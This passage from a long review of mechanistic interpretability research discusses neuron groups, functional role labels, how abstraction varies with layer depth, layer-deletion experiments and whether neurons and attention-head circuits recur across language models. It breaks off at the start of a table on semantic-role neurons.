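Shilov and colleagues then built a graph that connects two neurons if both were among the top five on the same prompts more often than expected by chance. Suppose two neurons are each in the top five on 1% of ten million prompts. By chance, they would appear together about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 32. The graph connects them only if they exceed the expected number by eight standard deviations, which here means appearing together about 1,250 times. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into groups of strongly connected neurons. One setting controls how fine the groups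 are, and since no value suited every behaviour, they pooled the results from six values.

They tested the groups on ten million new prompts. For each group and prompt, they chose a set of layers and measured how far switching off neurons in those layers moved the model's predictions, as a KL divergence:

| Test | Neurons switched off in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
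| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

Without the layer necessity test, a group could seem sufficient in layers that don't matter for the prompt, because the prediction would stay the same with or without the group.

At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. Requiring the group to account for at least four layers lowers this to 8.7%, and requiring twelve lowers it to 3.3%. Groups with at most 16 neurons cover 6.7% of prompts, which is much of the original 10.3%.

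As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers the same. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups. The shuffled groups cover this many partly because they still contain influential neurons, and partly because each prompt offers many combinations of groups and layers to try, as when one head is tested for many roles. Choosing neurons only by how active they are covered slightly fewer prompts, 2.5% to 2.7%.

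The label for the group that favours a vowel after "an", for example, holds in both directions. The group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". On 8,000 other prompts ending in "an", chosen without regard to the group, removing its six main neurons changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons hardly changed most predictions.

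Shilov and colleagues also tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing those six neurons. Keeping only the strongest, in layer 14, cut the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, and adding one from layer 5 cut it to 0.07. But with the strongest removed, keeping the layer 5 neuron and one from layer 12 still lowered it to about 0.2. They call this redundant voting, in which neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. So there is often no single correct answer to which neurons have a role. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a general problem for causal tests of networks, since several mechanisms may each be enough to produce the same behaviour.

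Shilov and colleagues wrote 23 labels for what the groups do and arranged them in eight classes. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then chose a label for each of 5,281 groups, based on up to 100 prompts per group and the predictions before and after the group was removed.

| Class | Share of explained prompts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
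| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

The classes are most common at different depths. Token-suppression neurons are concentrated in the latest layers that the study covers. Neurons for retrieval and computation peak around layers 17 to 22, and grammar neurons are more common from layer 18 on. Sub-word completion neurons, which finish words that the tokeniser has split, peak in the first layer and again around layers 15 to 17.

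The study shows that small groups of neurons recur across prompts, but people defined the eight classes. The graph connects neurons that work on the same prompts, and neurons with the same role usually work on different ones. For example, a neuron that detects "an" belongs in the same group as one that promotes vowel-initial words, not one that detects a closing bracket. The method therefore groups neurons by the behaviour they contribute to, and a single group can include different roles, such as detecting and writing.

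The shares also depend on the labelling model's instructions, which included rules for choosing between labels when several fit and the expected frequency of some labels from an earlier review by hand. Shilov and colleagues treat the classes as an illustration of possible functions. One could look for classes without presetting them by describing each group with measures that ignore its subject matter, such as how redundant it is, how many layers it spans and whether it raises or lowers scores, and then checking those measures for gaps. The "an" group and the group that copies names, which fails if it loses a single neuron, would probably differ widely in redundancy.

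### Roles in the eye of the observer

A deeper objection is that there are no roles to find, because a role exists only relative to a question that someone has chosen to ask. Craver's *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy* builds on Robert Cummins's influential account, in which a part's role is whatever capacity of the part helps explain a capacity of the system that contains it. If we want to explain the grammar of Llama-3.1-8B, the role of the six neurons is to promote words that start with a vowel. If we want to explain why the model keeps working after damage, their role is to back one another up. Neither answer is wrong, and there may be as many roles as there are capacities to explain.

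Current practice strengthens the objection. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that neurons and attention heads often don't match functional roles cleanly, and that researchers often infer a part's role from the effects of intervening on it. The role they infer then depends on which behaviour they measure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can break a network into parts and ask what each part does, or they can start with a concept and look for parts that match it. Sorting units into detectors, gates and mixers is closer to the second approach, which can miss anything that isn't on the list. For example, researchers had to study a small transformer that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) to understand that it used a Fourier transform.

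The usual reply is that a label is justified by what it predicts. Although we choose to ask about grammar, that choice doesn't determine whether switching off the six neurons changes the word after "an". Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defends beliefs in a related way, by comparing them to centres of gravity. Some of his critics thought centres of gravity were real and others thought they were useful fictions. Either way, a bus tips over when its centre of gravity is no longer above its wheelbase, and no special part of the bus has to be at that point. An archetype could be useful in the same way even if no neuron matches it exactly.

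This standard can easily be too lenient, because an elaborate enough labelling scheme can fit almost anything. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, in which a system really has a pattern if a short program is enough to interpret the system as having it. The label "promotes vowel-initial words after 'an'" does well on this test, but the 23 labels for neuron groups do worse because they need a long list of definitions, exceptions and rules of precedence.

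Predictive tests also can't single out one list of roles if several lists make the same predictions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches in toy networks have found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. The paper proposes testing the network on a wider range of questions, mostly through more targeted interventions, until the competing explanations give different answers. It treats explanations as useful models for prediction and control, which means giving up on finding the one true list. That seems reasonable, since people who want to monitor or edit a network need labels that predict well more than they need unique ones.

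Heads of the same type often lie at similar depths, so a role label may predict the effect of removing a head only because it indicates roughly where the head is. A fair test would fix the labels and cut-offs first, apply them to units that were not used to build the list, and compare the predictions with ones based only on layer number. The new prompts that Shilov and colleagues used test whether known groups behave consistently, which is an easier test to pass.

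Wang and colleagues did predict how one head would behave before testing it. Their model has two induction heads that were almost equally complex by the end of training, but one was much more complex when they measured complexity on computer code. They predicted that this head would specialise in the kinds of repetition found in code. When they ablated each head, this one mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The prediction is a good one, but it distinguishes two heads with the same label, so it supports a finer division than the list of types provides.

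## How roles are spread over depth and abstraction

A unit's depth is its layer number, often divided by the total number of layers to compare networks of different sizes. Abstraction is harder to define, because researchers must choose how to measure it. Many descriptions of language models assume that abstraction rises with depth, so that early layers process syntax, middle layers process meaning and late layers combine information from the whole text. If that were exactly right, saying that roles change with abstraction would add nothing to saying that they change with depth.

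### Three ways to measure abstraction

Clancy measures a unit's abstraction by how much of the network's input it depends on. In an image network with small windows, this amount grows steadily with depth. In a transformer, one attention layer can make a position depend on every earlier token, so the amount can reach its maximum in the first layer and no longer distinguish later layers. Counting only the tokens that noticeably change the unit's output would avoid this, but requires another cut-off.

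A second option is to train a probe for some property on each layer and treat the layer with the highest accuracy as where the model represents that property. If accuracy peaks in early layers for simple properties and in late layers for complicated ones, abstraction rises with depth. But this method requires ranking the properties by abstraction beforehand, and the peak shows where a property is easiest to read, which may not be where the model uses it.

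Intrinsic dimension needs no list of properties. A layer turns each text into a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and many texts form a cloud of points. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the cloud extends around a typical point. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even though it sits in three-dimensional space. In an evenly filled cloud of dimension $d$, the number of points within distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, then roughly

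$$d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

On the sheet of paper, the 20th neighbour is about 1.41 times as far away as the 10th. If it were only 1.07 times as far away, the cloud would have about ten dimensions.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied a refined version of this estimate to 20-token pieces of text in five 32-layer models. The dimension was in the tens, although each representation has 4,096 numbers. In four of the models it began rising around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B the peak lasted from layer 17 to 23. All five had another peak near the end, which was smaller except in OLMo. The main peak shrank a lot when the tokens were in random order and was absent in untrained models, so it seems to reflect something the models learned about language.

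Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the first full abstraction of the text. Texts that are close neighbours at the peak are often far apart at the input, so the representation has moved away from the raw tokens. The evidence that it has moved towards general properties comes mostly from probes, which start to do fairly well on syntax and meaning at around the same layers. An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues instead placed the crucial semantic processing in the low-dimensional valley after the peak. Dimension alone isn't enough to decide between these interpretations, since representations can have high dimension for reasons unrelated to abstraction.

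### Deleting and swapping layers

One can also study a layer by removing it. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. In a second test, they swapped two adjacent layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions without further training. Swapping did less damage than removal, which suggests that a layer can do much of its work without the output of the layer just before it.

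The first layer was an exception in every model. Deleting or swapping it made predictions extremely uncertain, rather than making the model repeat one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, but not in GPT-2.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported a similar pattern, in which deleting any layer except the very first made a nearly imperceptible difference to perplexity. In 2016, Veit and colleagues had found the same in ResNets, image networks with a residual stream, whereas networks without one broke down when they lost a layer. Deleting a layer from a network with a residual stream removes one term from a sum, while deleting one from a plain chain of layers cuts the only path through the network. The robustness therefore probably comes largely from the architecture, and it is weak evidence about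 what the middle layers do.

The fragility of the first layer can also be interpreted in several ways. Lad and colleagues treat this layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. That can't be strictly true, because the layer contains attention heads, including the ones in GPT-2 small that Gibson found summarising hundreds of words. They also used zero ablation, but mean ablation would better show how much of the damage comes from losing the layer's information.

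### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these tests with observations of 16 models from five families, and proposed that language models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Effect of changing the layers | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Join word pieces and names into units | Deleting the first layer ruins predictions | Heads attend mainly to nearby tokens |
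| Feature engineering (up to the middle) | Build features of meaning | Deleting a layer does little | Probes for word meaning do best here |
| Prediction ensembling (from the middle) | Turn features into likely next words | Deleting a layer does little | Prediction neurons appear |
| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Remove unsuitable candidates | Repeating late layers makes predictions more certain | Suppression neurons multiply |

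The deletion test separates the ends of the network from its middle, but it can't separate the feature engineering stage from the prediction ensembling stage, because the model tolerates the loss of a layer from either. The boundary between these two stages is based on two other observations. A probe that classifies whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences is most accurate in the middle layers. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the stream partway through, as though the network ended there, and its predictions stay very uncertain until about halfway and then move steadily towards the final one.

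The evidence for detokenization is more direct, but it doesn't quite match the deletion result. In Pythia 2.8B, one early head joins the pieces of long words. At the last piece of a word such as "refurbishments", it attends most strongly to the first piece, which it doesn't do for unrelated tokens. The first-layer peak in Shilov and colleagues' sub-word completion neurons also fits this stage. But deleting the first layer could break a model for many other reasons, so the failure isn't evidence that joining words is that layer's main job.

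The evidence for a prediction ensembling stage is mostly counts of neurons. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint of the network and peak at about 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons then outnumber them in the last few layers. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2. This implies that each kind makes up about 2% to 5% of a layer in GPT-2, so the neurons that mark these stages are a small minority in their layers. The counts may also be biased towards late layers because they rely on the vocabulary projection.

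To test whether such neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 of them to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model itself. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any one neuron. This shows that the information is spread over several neurons. But a probe with more inputs usually does better, so the result is only weak evidence that the neurons work together in any stronger sense.

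The evidence for the final stage includes an intervention in which Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half made the predictions more certain, and repeating those at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved scores on standard tests. However, entropy neurons in the last layers often make models less certain, which "sharpening" doesn't describe. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the stage "residual calibration", which fits both effects, and calls the scheme a hypothesis instead of a framework. Lad and colleagues also acknowledge that several stages can share a layer and that individual tokens may take different paths.

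### Abstraction that rises twice

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested whether successive layers represent steadily more complex properties. He trained classifiers on each of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B as it processed short texts such as "An apple" and "A church and organ". Properties of a single object, such as whether it is edible, were easiest to detect in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and analogies between two pairs in layers 10 to 15. The hardest analogy test used false examples such as "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Each half contains a related pair, so to succeed the classifier needs information about how the two halves compare.

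This is a rising hierarchy, though the gap between pairs and analogies is small. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies were easiest to read in layers 12 to 16. They then became much harder to read, before a second peak in layers 25 to 33. All four experiments on these properties showed both peaks. Both also appear in Qwen-2.5-72B, which has 80 layers too, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model.

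Bogdan then added about 100 words of filler after the short text and read the activity at the last word of the filler. The classifiers could still tell whether the two objects at the start were related, and they did best in deeper layers than before, around layer 35 in the large model. By Clancy's count, a unit carrying this information would be very abstract because it can depend on over 100 words, but the information is only a simple relation between two of them. Greater depth and more input therefore don't always mean more complex content, and a late layer can hold narrow facts from earlier in the text.

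Bogdan suggests that abstraction may fluctuate in large models, or that one hierarchy handles phrases and another handles the wider context. The two-hierarchy explanation seems to me more likely to be wrong, but the data don't firmly favour either.

The dip between the peaks falls where attention outputs start to carry information about the buried text, which is some evidence that those layers handle the wider context. Both peaks are also clearest in what each layer adds, so information about relations could remain in the residual stream while the layers in between add something else.

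### How grammatical categories travel through the layers

Words in the same text can also reach the same stage of processing at different depths. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) estimated intrinsic dimension separately for each part of speech in 539 documents. They used two decoders, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and two encoders, ModernBERT and BigBird, in which it can draw on the whole text. They conclude that the intrinsic dimension of function words such as "the", "she" and "of" rises and falls earlier in the network than that of content words.

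The detailed results are less regular. In Gemma, adverbs and verbs peak together with the function words, at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, while nouns and adjectives peak later. In Llama, prepositions peak at layer 4; pronouns, determiners and adverbs peak at layer 9; and every category peaks at layer 15. Pronouns and determiners peak again at layer 19. The categories become more alike in the last layers of all four models. If this is right, tokens in the same layer can be at different stages of processing, and a single label for the whole layer averages over them.

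In encoders, function words mostly keep the neighbours they had at the input, while in decoders they change neighbours more than other words do in the middle layers. The change in decoders more likely reflects the earlier context or the model's prediction of the next word than the explanation Vallisa and colleagues give, which is that a word like "the" can settle its grammatical relation only once the model has processed the noun after it. A decoder's representation of "the" never receives any information about a later noun.

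A classifier given only these geometric measurements, combined from all four models, distinguished function words from content words with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% when the measurements were shuffled. It identified the correct category out of seven 52.9% of the time, compared with 17.1% when shuffled. However, function words recur far more often within a document, which alone could give them distinctive neighbourhoods, and shuffling doesn't rule this out.

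### Whether deep models use their depth

A list of stages suggests that each layer builds on the one before. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, using maths word problems. They skipped one layer and measured how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changed:

$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

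Here $c_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the stream, and $\bar{c}_l$ is what it adds when an earlier layer is skipped. A value of 0 means that the later layer didn't depend on the skipped one. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less.

They then skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Late attention heads can still read from other positions, but the useful information they read there seems to come mostly from the first half. The size of attention's contribution also drops sharply around the middle. The skipping experiment is probably the best evidence that one role, context mixing, is concentrated at a particular depth, because it is an intervention and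 doesn't depend on labels for heads.

Late layers still affect the prediction of the next word about as much as early layers do. This seems to conflict with the finding that models tolerate the loss of a middle layer, but the two studies summarise their results differently. Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, while Lad and colleagues reported how often the top prediction stayed the same. A layer that is vital on only a few tokens would have a large maximum effect but rarely change the top prediction.

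Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder problems involve later layers, as they should if models used depth to build complicated results out of simpler ones. They computed the average depth of the layers that affect later tokens, weighted by the size of the effect. This average didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of reasoning steps in a question. They also trained linear maps from each layer of a smaller Qwen model to each layer of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. However, a linear map compares representations, and two layers can hold similar information after computing it differently. Deeper models also generally performed better in a comparison of 132 models, so the extra layers do something useful.

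*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends the finding to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for chat and for long reasoning. The models under-used their depth at every size, type of training and task difficulty tested, although the paper notes that measures of effective depth still need better validation. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds the same in 26 protein models from seven families, where a subset of the layers does most of the computation that matters later.

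One result from Llama fits poorly with the account of gated neurons. In most of the first half of the model, what a layer adds points against the residual stream, and in the second half it points along it. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the neurons' weights, where enrichment neurons are most common in the early-middle layers and depletion neurons in the late ones. Closed gates that leak a reversed signal could explain the first half, but not the second. The roles assigned from neurons' weights can therefore vary with depth differently from the effects of the layers that contain them.

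### Phases borrowed from earlier work

Studies of this kind can seem to agree more than they do, because some take their stages from earlier studies. *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) approximates each layer of GPT-2 by the linear map that best turns the layer's input into its output. It then computes the map's effective rank, which is the number of directions the map stretches by more than a set fraction of its largest stretch. A low effective rank means the layer compresses its input into few directions.

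| Layers of GPT-2 | Effective rank | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 683 | Token to feature |
| 1–2 | 740, 728 | Feature expansion |
| 3–4 | 323, 357 | Syntax analysis |
| 5–6 | 384, 419 | Semantic core |
| 7–9 | 468, 540, 628 | Context integration |
| 10 | 711 | Specialization |
| 11 | 756 | Output preparation |

The labels come from two earlier publications about BERT, not from the measurements. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this beside the table, yet conclude that the phases confirm a hierarchy like that of classical language-processing software. The measurements can't confirm labels that were assigned in advance. BERT is also an encoder, and the main finding of *CAST* is that encoders process text differently from decoders such as GPT-2.

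The effective ranks support at most one boundary. They fall by more than half between layers 2 and 3 and then climb smoothly, including where "syntax" gives way to "semantics" (357 to 384). Even that drop depends on the method, since the effective rank stayed high throughout when Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a technique that also captures curved relationships. A separate comparison of how similar the layers are to one another did yield three blocks without using the labels, but it doesn't show what any of the layers does.

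At roughly similar relative depths, the middle layers look compressed when measured by effective rank and expanded when measured by intrinsic dimension. Both can be true, because effective rank describes the map that a layer applies and intrinsic dimension describes the set of representations. But researchers could cite whichever measure matches their expectation that abstraction involves compression or expansion. A real test of imported stages would fix their boundaries first, then check whether a new measure changes more there than elsewhere.

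### Clancy's predictions against the evidence

*What's in the box* predicts how detectors, triggers and fluid units are distributed around the signifier divide, where the best description of a unit changes from its input to its effect. Nobody seems to have measured the three archetypes layer by layer, so the available evidence is indirect:

| Prediction | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
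| Detectors are much more common before the divide | Early layers of OPT contain token detectors | Unmeasured |
| Triggers cluster early | Early layers join word pieces, which is a detector's job | Unmeasured |
| Triggers cluster again at the divide | Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint | Unmeasured |
| Fluid units occur at every depth | Late layers make small adjustments to the stream | Unmeasured |
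| After the divide, effects describe units better than inputs do | Prediction and suppression neurons are concentrated late | Partly supported |

The midpoint transition in Llama 3.1 70B could be used to locate the divide without counting archetypes. Past that point, layers mostly refine the current prediction, and logit lens predictions start to agree with the final output. One could then check whether detectors become rarer or triggers cluster there without assuming the answer. However, a single midpoint may be too coarse. Clancy expects the divide to be sharper for abstract decisions, such as whether to catch a ball, than for the continuous work of guiding the hand, so different pathways could cross it differently.

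Output-side counts don't show how common each input-side archetype is. A neuron that promotes years could be either a detector or a trigger, so the number of detectors could rise, fall or stay the same as prediction neurons become more common. Similarly, a layer could make small adjustments with fluid units or with many detectors that each contribute a little.

Clancy argues that triggers should cluster in early layers because ignoring a difference early benefits everything built on top. If a curve detector ignores colour, so does every shape detector that uses it. A language model would gain in the same way from neurons that treat "Apple" and "apple" alike. Detokenization, which joins pieces such as "app" and "le" into one word, is a different operation because it needs both pieces. Evidence for it therefore supports early detectors but doesn't test whether triggers cluster early.

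The double peak is harder to explain, because a single divide with abstraction rising before it doesn't predict that relations become easy to read, then hard, then easy again. Clancy does allow for smaller divides within the input side, which framing triggers create. These could explain a second peak, but they could also explain almost any other pattern.

Clancy's frequency ratio is also difficult to measure in a transformer. It requires knowing how often each input is active, but a neuron's input is a residual stream that mixes the contributions of many earlier units, so one would have to treat each earlier neuron and head as a separate input. Gated neurons are also almost never exactly zero, so one must choose what counts as active. OPT is a good place to start because it uses ReLU neurons, which can be exactly zero. Its intrinsic dimension also peaks much later than Llama's in a network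 with the same number of layers. The concentration of detectors should shift with that peak if it follows abstraction, but stay at the same layers if it follows depth alone.

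## Whether the same roles recur across training runs, sizes and architectures

Most studies of depth look at one network or one family, but a list of roles is more useful if it also fits networks that nobody has examined. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes universality from motifs, patterns that repeat within a single network. The merging of left-facing and right-facing dog heads is a motif because similar merging happens elsewhere in InceptionV1. It would be universal if other networks did it too.

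### Features, circuits and roles

Two networks share a feature if, for example, each has a unit that is active on French text and not on other languages. They share a circuit if they also build that unit from similar parts connected in the same way. They share roles if both contain detectors, gates and context mixers, even if those units respond to different things.

Any of these can hold without the others. Two networks might share a feature for French but compute it with different circuits, one from single words such as "est" and the other by averaging over the whole text. A network trained on Finnish and one trained on Korean might both begin with layers full of word detectors but have no detectors in common. They could still share the induction circuit, because finding an earlier occurrence of a token and copying what followed it works in any language.

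Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four ways two networks can be similar. The networks may produce the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, hold the same information, or contain matching parts. The paper tests for matching parts, which is probably the most demanding of the four.

### Shared neurons in five copies of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues studied the easiest case, comparing five copies of GPT-2 small, and five of GPT-2 medium, that differ only in their random starting weights. They ran the copies on 100 million tokens, correlated each neuron's activations in one copy with those of every neuron in the others, and kept the best match.

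A good match could mean only that both copies hold the same information, spread over many neurons. To check this, they also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer of the other copies. They then subtracted the best mixture's correlation from the best neuron's and averaged over the other copies:

$$\text{excess} = \text{average of } (\rho_{\text{best neuron}} - \rho_{\text{best mixture}})$$

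They counted a neuron as universal if the average for its best matches was more than 0.5 above the average for the mixtures. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 passes if the mixtures average 0.2, but not if they average 0.5, even though the other copies hold its information in both cases.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow, but Pythia 160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 small than to GPT-2 medium, so size can't be the whole explanation.

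The universal neurons tend to have large weights and strongly negative constants, and they are rarely active, as one would expect of neurons that detect a single pattern. Most of those that Gurnee and colleagues could interpret fall into a few families:

| Family | Active when | Where in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | The current token is a particular word or word piece | Mostly the first two layers |
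| Previous token | The token before is, for example, a comma | Mostly layers 4–6 |
| Position | The token is at a certain place in the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | The text has a negation, a plural or a certain verb form | All depths |
| Semantic | The text concerns a topic or place, such as medicine or Canada | Not tied to a depth |

One group of unigram neurons, covering 18 of the 26 letters, responds to single letters and, more weakly, to words that start with them. These families differ in content, but nearly all their members are detectors. The correlation test therefore shows that some detectors recur but provides little evidence about other roles.

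The evidence that roles recur comes from the weights. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become more common after the midpoint and suppression neurons predominate at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. Neurons that are active most of the time show the recurrence even more clearly. Their input and output weights are opposed in every one of these models, yet their excess correlation is low, which means the individual neurons don't match across models.

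### When shared neurons appear during training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison for GPT-2 small at three points in training. It compared one copy with each of the others instead of averaging, so its shares aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Training steps | Shared at a cut-off of 0.4 | Shared at 0.5 | Shared at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
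| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

These steps are 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training. Changing the cut-off changes the share of universal neurons almost fivefold, while training from the first to the last of these steps raises it by only about a fifth. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one step were still universal at the next. This persistence was above 90% in the last two layers, lowest in layers 2 to 5, and in between in the other early layers.

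Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons' outputs to zero. This changed the predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer, while removing all the other neurons had a minimal effect. The second result is hard to believe, because it would mean that GPT-2 small can lose about 95% of its neurons with little change in its predictions. The control may have used a smaller sample of neurons, or the figures may compare averages that hide the difference in size between the two groups. The first-layer result also has a simpler explanation, since almost any damage to that layer is harmful.

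Clancy hypothesizes that fluid units form first and that detectors and triggers then build up from both ends of the network towards the middle. The high persistence at the ends fits this, because units that form earlier should settle earlier. However, the universal neurons became more common mainly in deeper layers, whereas Clancy would expect most of the growth at this stage to be in the middle.

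The three snapshots also start too late. By step 100,000, the share of universal neurons had already reached 83% of its value at step 300,000, so most of them appeared before the first snapshot. Induction heads in Pythia form in the first 1% of training. A fair test of Clancy's hypothesis would need many snapshots from that early period and a measure that directly distinguishes detectors from fluid units, since a neuron can be discrete without being universal.

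Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among the universal neurons in trained models, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. This counts slightly against Clancy's account, in which redundant units compete until one wins and the rest take on other roles. But few of the near-duplicates have nearly identical weights, so they may respond alike only on common inputs and differently on rare ones.

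### One task, three mechanisms

Circuits might recur even if features recur only partly, because a task may have only one good solution. Yongzhong Xu (2026) tested this in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, using three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same collection as OLMo.

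The best-known of the four tasks is indirect-object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". An earlier study of GPT-2 small found "name-mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it, and "S-inhibition" heads, which attend to the repeated "John" and make it less likely. The other three tasks are completing a range of years with a later year, continuing a sequence such as days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city.

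For each task, Xu picked heads by their attention patterns, usually the five that attended most strongly to the relevant word, and mean-ablated them together. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers, in ten different draws. Xu also ablated each model's previous-token and induction heads. The table gives the group that Xu names as the main one in each case and the change in accuracy when it is removed, in percentage points:

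| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token heads (−82) | S-inhibition heads (−32) | Name-mover heads (−18) |
| Later year | Heads that attend to the first year (−69) | No group (−1 at most) | Previous-token heads (−6) |
| Next in sequence | Heads that fit the task (−38) | Heads that fit the task (−81) | Previous-token heads (−58) |
| Who lives where | Heads that fit the task (+37) | Previous-token heads (−32) | Previous-token heads (−38) |

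All three models nearly always ranked the indirect object above the subject, but each relied on a different type of head. In Pythia, removing the heads that looked like name-movers raised accuracy by 7 points, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads made the model rank the wrong name higher. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads raised accuracy by 26 points, while removing the name-mover heads lowered it by 18. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left the top answer unchanged but cut its lead over the other name from 3.95 to 0.95, an effect that accuracy alone would not show.

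Xu sorts groups of heads into five categories. A group is a primary cause if removing it harms performance on the task most, and at least three times as much as removing random heads. It is a secondary cause if another group matters more. A correlate has the right attention pattern but isn't needed for the task. An interferer makes the model worse at the task, and a null group has no more effect than random heads.

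Removing a group of five heads raised Pythia's accuracy from 49% to 86%, the +37 in the table. This is the only clear case of interference, since OLMoE's gain of 26 points didn't come from any individual head. Four of Pythia's five heads mainly attended to the first token. When Xu excluded such heads and picked five others, removing those lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same correction failed in OLMo, where heads that mostly attend to the first token also perform the task.

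Xu's conclusion that no two of the twelve combinations share a main group of heads with a comparable effect seems too strong. Previous-token heads are the main group in five of the twelve, and the effects of −32 and −38 in the last row are similar. A few head types cover most of the table, so the types recur, though their importance for a given task varies. Xu also suggests that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks, but the evidence is one model and three tasks, and in one of those tasks previous-token heads led other heads by about a point.

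The numbers also warrant caution. For the sequence task in OLMo, removing random heads from the same layer caused an average drop of 58 points, so most of the 81-point drop isn't specific to the selected heads. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the indirect object on only 57% of prompts, which is odd because the original circuit was found in that model. The prompts or code may differ from the original study's in a way that matters.

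Each model also comes from a single training run. In a separate experiment by Xu with six copies of a small model, the particular heads that did induction differed from copy to copy. Nobody has tested whether the main type of head for a task also differs.

### How size changes the effect of selective neurons

A unit can also keep its apparent speciality in a larger model but lose its importance. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, studied neurons that are selective for semantic roles, meaning who did something, when, where and how. These roles describe content, not functions such as detecting or gating. The researchers trained four models of different sizes, then trained each to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" They switched off up to 20 selective neurons per layer and measured how much the model's answers overlapped with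 the correct ones. They ran a similar test on GPT-2 and Pythia.

| Model | Parameters | Change without "agent" neurons | Change without "time" neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
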